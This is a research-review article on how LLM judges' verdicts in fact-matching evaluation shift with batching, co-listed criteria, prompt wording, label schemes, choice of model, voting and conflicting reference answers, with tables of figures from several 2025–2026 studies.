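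The area under the ROC curve depends only on how the judge ranks the items, so it doesn't change when the judge becomes uniformly stricter or more lenient. Qwen3-4B marked 43% of student answers correct when it graded them one at a time but only 34% when it graded them in batches, while the area under the curve rose slightly, from 0.796 to 0.805. If those answers had been reference facts, batching alone would have lowered factual recall by nine points, yet the judge would have appeared to improve on the usual check against human labels.

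### Order, position and neighbours

Putting an item in a new random batch changes its position, its neighbours and their order all at once. Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by changing some of the three and keeping the others fixed. For example, they kept an item with the same 24 neighbours but reordered the neighbours.

On grading and harm, the order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of the difference between two batches, depending on the model and task, and the item's own position accounted for 9% to 32%. Which neighbours the item had mattered less, accounting for 11% to 22% in a follow-up experiment where every batch was graded in nine different orders. The rest came from combinations of position and neighbours.

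A judge can give different verdicts on the same facts when their order changes. Reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions on the item in first position, compared with about 10% to 12% at the other positions tested. The model has read all the items when it writes its first verdict, but there are no earlier verdicts that could affect that one.

To test the two channels directly, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item and replaced the earlier verdicts, the neighbours' texts, or both with those from another batch. Replacing the verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, which is less than the two effects added together. A mismatch between texts and verdicts may itself change decisions, so the first two ranges probably exaggerate each channel's effect a little. But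 the content of the earlier verdicts clearly matters, because lowering each of them by one grade changed 8% to 54% of the decisions on the chosen item.

In fact matching, a false match early in the list adds one fact to the score and may also affect the later verdicts, because it becomes part of the input for each of them.

### Why small shifts flip many verdicts

The other facts in a prompt may change many verdicts even if they affect the judge's assessment of each fact only slightly. Suppose the judge has a latent (unobserved) score for each fact and accepts the fact if its score exceeds a threshold. Scores differ mostly because the facts differ, but the surrounding facts also raise or lower each score a little, which changes the verdict if the score crosses the threshold.

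Let D be the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the surroundings. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, so that the judge accepts half of the items, the share of decisions that differ between two random batches is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

For D = 0.01, a source of variation that makes up only 1% of the variance changes about 4.5% of decisions (√0.02/π), or one in 22.

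The effect is surprisingly large because of the square root. If scores typically vary by 10 points, their variance is 100, and 1% of that is 1, which corresponds to a typical shift of one point. Decisions flip for items within about a point of the threshold, and the number of such items grows in proportion to the shift, not to its square. But the loss in the area under the ROC curve is roughly proportional to D itself, so it is small when D is small.

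Xie and Alanwar estimate that D was between 0.06 and 0.24 on grading and harm. The formula gives 11% and 22% for these values, close to the range they observed.

### What voting can and can't fix

One remedy is to run the same batch several times in different orders and take the majority verdict on each item, but this reduces flips slowly. Averaging an item's scores over four unrelated batches would divide the variance from the surroundings by four but only halve the number of flips, because that number falls with the square root of the variance. A majority vote does worse because it ignores how close each score was to the threshold. Reordering also leaves each item with the same other items in the prompt, so their influence never averages out.

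Xie and Alanwar measured how many of the differences between two random batches remained after voting:

| Orders per batch | Share of changed decisions that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Nine orders cost nine times as much as one and removed less than half of the problem.

Voting over entirely new batches changes each item's neighbours too, but it doesn't reproduce the verdicts that the judge gives to items judged alone. A single random batch disagreed with those verdicts on 10.9% to 19.8% of items, and the majority of fifteen batches still disagreed on 8.4% to 17.8%. Batching therefore adds random noise and also moves the verdicts on particular items in a consistent direction.

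Checking an item on its own removes the influence of other items, but the verdict isn't necessarily better than one from checking it in batches. Xie and Alanwar took the items on which the verdict on the item alone differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, and compared both with the human labels. The majority verdict was right more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

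### Several criteria for one answer

The items in those batches were unrelated, whereas reference facts all concern the same generated answer. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines a closer case, in which a judge checks one answer against several criteria. It calls it "rubric interference" when the other criteria in the prompt change the verdict on one criterion.

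One of its datasets, HealthBench, consists of medical conversations, each with its own list of criteria. The judge checked up to 10 criteria per conversation, first separately and then jointly. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the separate and joint verdicts agreed on 88.7% of criteria, but they agreed on every criterion for only 36% of the answers. When the experimenters repeated a prompt with a different random seed, each model's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time, so ordinary randomness doesn't explain the disagreement.

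The two percentages are compatible because an answer counts as fully consistent only if none of its verdicts changes. If each verdict stays the same with probability p and the changes are independent, all n verdicts stay the same with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For p = 0.887 and n = 8.5, that is 0.36. The study also drew random subsets of two, four and eight criteria, and these make it possible to check the calculation:

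| Criteria in the prompt | Agreement on single criteria | Expected share of answers with no change | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37.3% | 35.0% |

The observed shares are close to what we would expect if each verdict changed independently. So the changes don't cluster in a few difficult answers, and most answers with a long list of criteria will have at least one changed verdict. With eight reference facts, a judge like this would change about 0.9 verdicts per answer on average. Each change moves factual recall by 0.125 unless a change in the opposite direction cancels it out.

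The table also shows that agreement on individual criteria hardly falls when the prompt contains eight criteria instead of two. On this dataset, nearly all the interference appears as soon as the judge sees a second criterion. Together with Xie and Alanwar's result for batches of five, this suggests that a cap such as AutoNuggetizer's 10 nuggets per call offers limited protection. The number of criteria mattered more on ResearchQA, a dataset where judges score answers to scientific questions on a five-point scale. Agreement for the same model fell there from 83.7% with two criteria to 76.0% with eight.

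The experimenters set aside only 50 of the 500 HealthBench conversations for testing, so 36% corresponds to 18 answers. The agreement on single criteria is more reliable because it is based on several hundred verdicts.

### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The same study proposes a remedy called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment, or SARA. Distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a larger one. SARA instead trains a model to imitate itself in an easier setting, where it sees only one criterion. Each training step has four parts:

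1. The model checks all the criteria in one reply and writes a short analysis and a verdict for each.
2. A program cuts the reply into segments, one per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher, processes each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt. This gives the probability that the teacher would have assigned to each successive word.
4. Training moves the model's own probabilities, which it computed with all the criteria in view, towards the teacher's.

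A second training objective preserves the reply's verdicts and layout. Without it, the model took only tens of training steps to lose the ability to produce a structured reply. The program also shuffles the criteria, and it sometimes adds irrelevant ones so that the model learns to ignore them.

The table shows how often separate and joint verdicts agreed before and after training.

| Model | HealthBench, single criteria | HealthBench, whole answers | ResearchQA, single criteria | ResearchQA, whole answers |
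|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 22% → 34% | 77.4% → 91.4% | 22% → 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 34% → 38% | 76.8% → 90.0% | 23% → 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 36% → 36% | 72.0% → 88.0% | 25% → 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 8% → 18% | 71.1% → 85.3% | 12% → 34% |

Every model improved substantially on ResearchQA. On HealthBench, whose yes-or-no verdicts are closer to fact matching, the smaller models improved, but Qwen3-32B didn't. Some of the improvement carried over to new material, as Qwen3-14B's agreement on HealthBench rose from 87.4% to 89.0% after training on ResearchQA alone.

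A clue to what changed comes from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes as the model writes the next word. In ten ResearchQA examples, the untrained Qwen3-14B gave about 17% of its measured attention to the analysis of the first criterion while writing about the second. Training reduced this to about 5%. This fits the idea that the model's earlier judgments influence its later ones.

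Making verdicts more consistent doesn't always make them better. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an outside reference on HealthBench. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria when it checked them jointly and on 72.9% when it checked them separately. SARA moved Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts closer to its separate ones, which lowered the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 to 73.1%. The other three models' joint verdicts moved slightly closer to GPT-4.1's. SARA therefore makes most sense when separate checking is known to be more accurate than joint checking.

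SARA also offsets some of the saving from joint checking, because the trained models write longer analyses. Qwen3-8B's average HealthBench reply grew from 405 tokens to 611. The gains were much smaller when the model reasoned before replying, as many current judges do. In that mode, Qwen3-14B's share of fully consistent answers on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%.

### Do stronger judges have the same problem?

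Joint checking can make a weak judge more lenient. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and joint checking with two open judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, on medical and scientific answers. It treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. Joint checking lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It led Qwen2.5-3B to accept more criteria, both rightly and wrongly, and the increase was larger in the early and middle parts of the list than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

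A more lenient judge is less able to tell answers apart. Zhang and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each question and counted how often two of them received the same score. For scientific answers, joint checking by Qwen2.5-3B raised the share of tied pairs from 32.5% to 57.0% with one answering model and from 26.3% to 63.6% with another. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the share stayed at about 33% for the first model and rose from 28.9% to 35.9% for the second. A similar shift in fact matching would add false matches and raise every system's factual recall, and the weakest systems would have the most room to rise.

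Current commercial models also change their verdicts when the prompt contains other criteria, but this has little overall effect on accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch gave three fast, lower-priced models 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels. Each model judged every pair twice, once with only that criterion in the prompt and once with all of the text's criteria. One benchmark, RiceChem, resembles fact matching because the model checks whether a student's chemistry answer contains specific points.

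| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differed between separate and joint checking | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the joint prompt was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| RiceChem verdicts that differed between separate and joint checking | 11.8% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Change in RiceChem accuracy with joint checking, in points | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |

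The second row comes from a tenth of the texts. On those texts, switching between separate and joint checking changed verdicts more often than repeating the joint prompt did, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so some of this difference could come from vendors updating their models in between.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared each judge's accuracy with and without joint checking on nine test sets, and found a clear change in only four of the 27 comparisons. Joint checking raised accuracy by about six points for two of the judges on essays by language learners. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to general questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. None of the changes on RiceChem was clear. But Peng and colleagues found that joint checking lowered their judges' accuracy, so the commercial results don't settle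 how joint checking affects accuracy.

None of these experiments asked a judge to link two lists of facts. The judges, mostly small open models, graded separate items or checked criteria against a text. Single-prompt matching could be more vulnerable, because the judge writes links as well as verdicts, and using a generated fact for one link might affect whether the judge uses it again. It could also be less vulnerable, since Su and colleagues' results with database tables suggest that a model sometimes links items better when it can compare all the candidates. An evaluator can test a particular judge without human labels by shuffling the reference facts or re-running some of them alone.

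### The cost of checking facts separately

The main argument for joint checking is that it costs less, because the instructions, the question and the generated answer are sent once instead of in each of thirteen separate calls. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2026 study by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 texts saved more than 80% of token costs and reduced accuracy by less than two points for most current models. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable if an evaluator needs only an average over thousands of texts and batching doesn't shift that average. It is harder to justify when a single verdict has consequences, such as whether a patient's summary mentions an allergy.

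Joint checking often reduces costs by less than it reduces the number of requests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, it cut requests by 80%, from 5,003 to 1,021, but cut costs by only 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. Most of the money went on the models' output, including their reasoning, and they still had to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. A failed joint request also loses more verdicts. Five failed requests to DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts in the joint runs, while nine failed requests lost nine verdicts in the separate runs.

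*Prompt caching* can further reduce the cost of checking each reference fact separately. The provider stores its processing of the opening part of a prompt, called the prefix, and charges less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. For fact matching, the prefix should contain the instructions, the question and the generated answer. The reference fact should come last, so that only the end of the prompt changes between calls.

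Suppose the prefix has S tokens, each of k reference facts has L tokens, and a cached token costs a fraction c of the normal price. Leaving aside any surcharge for storing the prefix, the input costs as much as

$$S + (k-1)\,cS + kL$$

ordinary tokens. The first call pays for the prefix in full, and the others pay the reduced rate. For a prefix of 1,000 tokens, 13 facts of 30 tokens each and a cached price of one tenth, the costs are:

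| Method | Input cost, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| One joint call | 1,390 |
| 13 separate calls without caching | 13,390 |
| 13 separate calls with caching | 2,590 |

Caching reduces the input cost of separate checking from nearly ten times that of joint checking to less than twice. It doesn't reduce the output cost, which may be higher with separate checking because the model starts its reasoning again for each fact. In Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, Luna used about twice as many reasoning tokens with separate checking as with joint checking.

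A cache can reuse the text under evaluation only if that text comes before the parts of the prompt that change. Rao and Callison-Burch's separate prompts put the criterion before the text, so the cache covered only the general instructions, and Luna processed the text again in almost every call. Commercial providers also set a minimum length for a stored prefix, which Xie and Alanwar put at 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. A short answer may fall below that minimum, but an evaluator who runs an open model on their own machines can reuse a prefix of any length.

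## How strict the judge is: wording, labels and choice of model

Checking each fact in its own call stops the other facts from affecting the verdict, but the verdict still depends on how much of the fact the judge requires the answer to express. This requirement is the judge's *strictness*. It determines the verdict when the answer expresses only part of the fact, but hardly matters when the answer states the fact outright or never mentions it. Evaluators can adjust strictness by rewording the prompt or changing the labels, and they often change it by accident when they switch models.

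### A match as a threshold

Suppose again that a judge accepts a reference fact if its score, here for how fully the answer expresses the fact, exceeds a threshold. The same reading of the half-covered Coltrane fact can then produce three different values for factual recall:

| Rule for a half-covered fact | Credit for the Coltrane fact | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, strict | 0 | 0.50 |
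| Three labels, half credit for the middle one | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Two labels, lenient | 1 | 0.75 |

Strictness is separate from the ability to tell covered facts from uncovered ones. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, measures the two separately, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to language models. Let H be the share of covered facts that the judge accepts and F the share of uncovered facts that it accepts. The function z turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. In the simplest version of the theory,

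$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here d′ is the judge's sensitivity, and c is its threshold, which is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how far apart the two can be. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each including a random selection from a list of ten claims, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer for all ten claims. Most missing claims were replaced by a sentence on the same narrow topic that asserted something else, much like the sentence about the other Bill Evans.

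On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. These 84 false matches and one missed match raised factual recall by about 0.046 on average. The error rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.35 and a threshold (c) of about −0.9, where zero is neutral and negative values are lenient. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, Haiku would have made each kind of error about 1.5% of the time. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single missed match, but it suggests most of the errors came from leniency.

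People don't share a single threshold either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that applied the right section of the law without giving its number. Three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, and three language models gave it scores in between.

Models are sometimes stricter than people and sometimes more lenient. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that three model judges were stricter than experts, probably because they interpreted partly fulfilled criteria differently. Pradeep and colleagues also found their model a little stricter than NIST's assessors. But in *CalibratedRubric* (2026), model judges marked 55.6% to 62.9% of criteria as met on a benchmark where people had marked 47.1%. Experts also disagree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, two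 experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at 0.61.

### Two labels or three

The credit given for partial coverage can change scores considerably. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three research agents against 2,593 criteria written by people. The judge labelled each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and the experimenters calculated scores twice, once with half credit for partial satisfaction and once with none. The last column gives the score with full credit, calculated by adding the difference between those two scores to the half-credit score.

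| System | No credit for partial | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.739 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.597 | 0.664 | 0.731 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.487 | 0.566 | 0.645 |

The ranking stays the same, but each system's score can vary by 12 to 16 points without any change in the judge's labels.

Judges agree with people more closely when there are only two labels. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. It was 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels, and 0.72 to 0.76 after they merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 3,695 criteria about research reports. Merging the labels raised macro-F1 from 0.806 to 0.893 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.630 to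 0.865 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Part of this gain is automatic, because merging two labels can remove disagreements but never create them. For example, if a judge chooses "partially satisfied" and a person chooses "not satisfied", they agree once those labels are merged. Guessing also scores about 0.5 with two equally common labels but only 0.33 with three. The figures do show that much of the disagreement concerns partial coverage, but they aren't evidence that a score without partial credit measures completeness better.

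Both teams collected three labels and merged them afterwards. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) similarly recommends asking every judge for a graded verdict and applying one cut-off rule to all of them. Otherwise a comparison mixes ability with strictness, and the weaker judge can appear more sensitive just because its default threshold is lower.

How much credit partial support should get also depends on the length of the answer key. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which applied AutoNuggetizer to chatbot answers, counted partial support because the strict score was too harsh for questions with few nuggets. With two nuggets, for example, strict recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

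### Current judges on one criterion at a time

RuVerBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, is the most direct measure of how well judges apply a fixed threshold. Each of its 2,458 cases has one output, one criterion and a human label. In 1,615 cases the output is a research agent's report, with an average length of about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 it is the record of a coding agent's work, with an average length of about 49,400 tokens. Under the labelling rules, a paraphrase can satisfy a criterion but an output that leaves out a required detail cannot, so the Coltrane fact would count as not satisfied.

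The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the 18 models, all available by spring 2026. The middle column covers the criteria about factual claims and evidence, which are the closest to fact matching.

| Judge | Research reports | Factual criteria in reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
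| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | – | 90.5 |

Two groups of people independently labelled every case. They agreed on 90.4% of them, and Peng and colleagues rechecked the rest. The human score is the average of the two groups' scores against the final labels. This favours the people, because whenever both groups agreed, their shared label became the final one. Gemini had no such advantage but still matched the human score on reports. On the long coding records, the best model scored slightly below the people, and the smaller models scored much lower.

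When Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations for wrong verdicts, they found two main types of error. *Partial satisfaction* produces false matches because the judge accepts fragments as if they met the whole criterion. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. *Requirement expansion* produces missed matches because the judge adds a condition that isn't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described GitHub's filters for code matching public sources because the answer didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

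A model's strictness also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and more permissive on reports, while Opus was the reverse. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Opus mostly failed on different cases. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records, which is too little for a few hard cases to have caused most of the errors.

RuVerBench also shows that checking several criteria in one call can make the judge much less accurate when the text is long. On reports, putting two to four criteria in one call changed the six tested models' scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding records, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five, which would take its usual score of about 81 down to chance level. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of decisions the judge must make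 over one long record. Fact matching usually involves shorter texts, so the results for reports are the better guide.

### Asking for strict or flexible judgment

A simple way to make a judge stricter or more lenient is to change its instructions. Peng and colleagues separately tested two additions to their prompt, one requiring explicit and complete coverage and the other allowing equivalent wording, on six models and a fifth of the benchmark. On reports, the strict addition lowered accuracy for four models and changed scores by −4.0 to +1.0 points, while the flexible one changed them by −2.5 to +2.4. These effects are small, perhaps because the default prompt already included instructions to accept paraphrases and reject partial coverage.

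The changes were larger on coding records. The strict paragraph raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. But this sample had only about 170 cases, and the agent had probably failed the criterion in fewer than 30 of them, so a few changed verdicts can move the score by several points.

Judges respond much more when the new wording changes the rule itself. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) switched four judges from a strict safety policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", as the new policy required. Evaluators can therefore expect a judge to react to an explicit rule about whether half-covered facts count.

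### Sixty judges and 600 answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 judges, one for each combination of ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge used the known correct answers to mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions true or false. This resembles matching with one reference fact per question.

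The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst judge was right 92.7% of the time. These figures are inflated because the labels rest partly on the judges' own votes. When at least 90% of the judges agreed on an answer, their verdict became the correct label, and people resolved only the remaining 47 answers. All 60 judges agreed on 429 answers, so none of them could be wrong on those, and average accuracy on the 124 nearly unanimous answers could not fall below 90%. The overall average would therefore have been at least 90.1% even if every judge had been wrong on all 47 answers that people resolved. On those 47, the judges were right 64.4% of the time.

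Vaugrante and Hagendorff define a judge's leniency as the share of its errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Multiplying these shares by the number of errors gives the number of wrong answers the judge accepted with each prompt. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Errors | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
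|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| More instructions and 4 examples | 386 | 283 | 103 |
| Detailed rules, steps and 14 examples | 475 | 249 | 226 |

The longest prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances but added 150 wrong rejections. The cause may be a rule in that prompt rather than its length. Under the rule, one critical error makes the whole response false, even if the final answer looks plausible, so a judge that followed it could reject a correct result because of a flaw in the reasoning. Two thirds of the judges whose votes set the labels were not given the rule, so such a rejection would often count as an error.

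The best prompt depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Where false matches are dangerous, the strictest prompt may be the best choice even though it makes more errors overall.

The choice of model mattered most. Changing only the model altered 36.5% of verdicts on the ambiguous answers, compared with 17.5% for changing the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash had similar accuracy (95.6% and 94.1%) but very different leniency (41.1% and 97.2%). Gemini was also permissive in LongRecall. In this experiment, it may have favoured answers from its own model family, but the experiment can't test this because it had only one answering model.

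Reasoning effort made little difference. Lowering it from the default setting to the low one changed accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4% and leniency from 69.2% to 66.9%. An evaluator with a similar task could probably save money by using the low setting. The judges could still reason at that setting, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

### Examples, rewritten criteria and explanations

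Short examples inside a criterion help a little. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without a few examples in parentheses, such as the name of a relevant policy. When the judge chose between two labels, the examples raised its macro-F1 against human labels by one to three points.

Having a language model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples did much more harm, lowering agreement with people by 19 to 22 points. This is probably because each added qualifier makes a criterion harder to meet. For example, if the model added the year of the first Hot Five recordings to the Armstrong fact, the jazz answer would no longer cover it, but the human label would still be "covered".

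Rewriting the judge's instructions is safer if it adds no requirements. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify grading instructions but told it not to introduce new ideas. The rewrite did not detectably change the judge's agreement with people on any of three datasets.

In their main experiment, five judges applied each part of the instructions, and the editor then rewrote only the parts on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several judges, but didn't measurably change their agreement with the experts' ratings. The clearer wording had given the judges a common threshold that was no closer to the experts' threshold.

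There is little evidence that asking for an explanation first makes verdicts more accurate. Han and Kim also tried HealthBench's official grading prompt, which requires an explanation before the verdict. Its macro-F1 against doctors' verdicts was 0.62, the lowest of six conditions, compared with 0.68 for the original instructions. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the lower score.

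### Repeated runs and majority votes

Some judges almost always repeat their verdicts, while others are less consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 checked 510 criteria five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. Han and Kim measured run-to-run disagreement of 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna on news summaries, but close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

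Testing a change of wording also requires knowing how often the judge repeats its verdicts when the wording stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares a judge's agreement across two equivalent prompts with its agreement across repeated runs of one prompt. If a judge repeats 98% of its verdicts under the same prompt and 94% under a reworded one, the rewording accounts for about four percentage points of disagreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report no such baseline, so the 2.0% of verdicts that changed when they altered their judges' reasoning effort may only reflect ordinary variation between runs.

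A stable judge can still be wrong, since a judge that accepts every fact is perfectly stable. Haiku gave repeatable judgements in one study but accepted a tenth of the absent claims in Zhu's. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, therefore first check whether typing errors, line breaks and synonyms in the prompt affect the judge's ratings. They compare the judge with people only if it passes.

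Majority voting over repeated runs shows the difference between random and consistent errors. If a judge gives the right verdict on a fact with probability p, and its runs are independent, a majority of k votes (k odd) is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Taking the majority of three independent verdicts improves accuracy only on comparisons the judge gets right more than half the time. If each verdict has a 0.8 chance of being correct, voting raises the chance to about 0.90. If each has a 0.2 chance, voting lowers it to about 0.10.

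On RuVerBench, using five votes instead of one changed the six models' scores by between −0.1 and +1.1 points on reports and between −0.1 and +4.3 points on coding records. Further votes added little, and GPT-OSS-120B's coding score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. This model was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria. A single run was right on only 10.5% of those criteria, so nearly all of these errors recurred across runs.

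Votes from different models should work better, since the leading models fail on different cases. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging the ratings of three judges based on different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings of sentiment and toxicity by 35% to 37%. But different models can also make the same mistake. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports that the majority of a panel was wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks, which mostly asked the panel to choose between two answers.

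Some reliability statistics need neither repeated runs nor human labels, but they can mislead. Zhu calculated one of them, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it did not reveal the 84 false matches. Finding those requires checking the verdicts on a sample of facts with known labels and calculating separate rates for false and missed matches.

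## When the reference is incomplete, wrong or contradicts what the judge knows

A judge with a well-chosen threshold can still go wrong by checking whether a fact is true. It should check only whether the answer expresses the reference fact, because whoever writes the answer key is responsible for its accuracy.

Judges mix up the two questions because they also draw on what they learned in training. A judge can wrongly credit an answer with *Giant Steps* because it has learned of the album, but the same kind of knowledge can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the answer key wrongly places the Hot Five recordings in New York, and an answer repeats the mistake. The answer expresses the reference fact, but a judge that has learned that Armstrong made them in Chicago may reject it, which is a missed match.

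### Swapping the reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference* tests what judges do when the reference answer contradicts what they know. The experimenters took short-answer questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. For a random swap, they used another answer of the same type, such as a different person's name. For a plausible swap, they used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5 and kept it only if none of their thirteen judges marked it correct.

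Zhang only swapped references between examples, but another study replaced references and also had GPT-4o write a false answer to match each replacement. The judge compared the true answer and the false one with each reference. When the reference is false, a judge that ignores it and relies on its own knowledge gets every verdict wrong, while guessing gets half of them right.

In one case, both the swapped reference and the answer named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge marked the answer incorrect, reasoning that the reference was wrong, that the answer repeated the error and that the right name was Shere Khan.

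The largest losses came from random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns give error rates with the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers rejected | True but non-matching answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 69.7% | 57.9% |
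| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 7.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |

Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Qwen-3-4B mostly rejected answers that matched the false reference, which would lower factual recall, while its reasoning version mostly accepted true answers that didn't match, which would raise recall. The experiment doesn't test whether a judge would credit *Giant Steps* to an answer that omits it, which is a slightly different error.

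Random swaps are an extreme test, because a judge could reasonably take "Bing Russell" for a mistake in the data. Plausible swaps are more like the errors in a real answer key, and they had a smaller effect. GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points on them, depending on the dataset, compared with 27 to 49 on random swaps.

The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy. When the experimenters replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the judge had given, its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell further when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and further for long-established facts than for fast-changing ones. A reference that contains recent news may therefore cause less conflict than one that contradicts a textbook.

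### Prompts and newer models

The experimenters tried several prompts on GPT-4o. Telling it to base its verdict only on the reference reduced its losses on random swaps by 30% to 40%, but its losses on plausible swaps by less than two points. Asking it to reason first reduced its losses on plausible swaps on every dataset, for example from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA, which asks about people and other entities. But its losses on random swaps rose on three of the four datasets, reaching 66.2 points on SciQ. The experimenters read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had used outside knowledge to overrule the reference.

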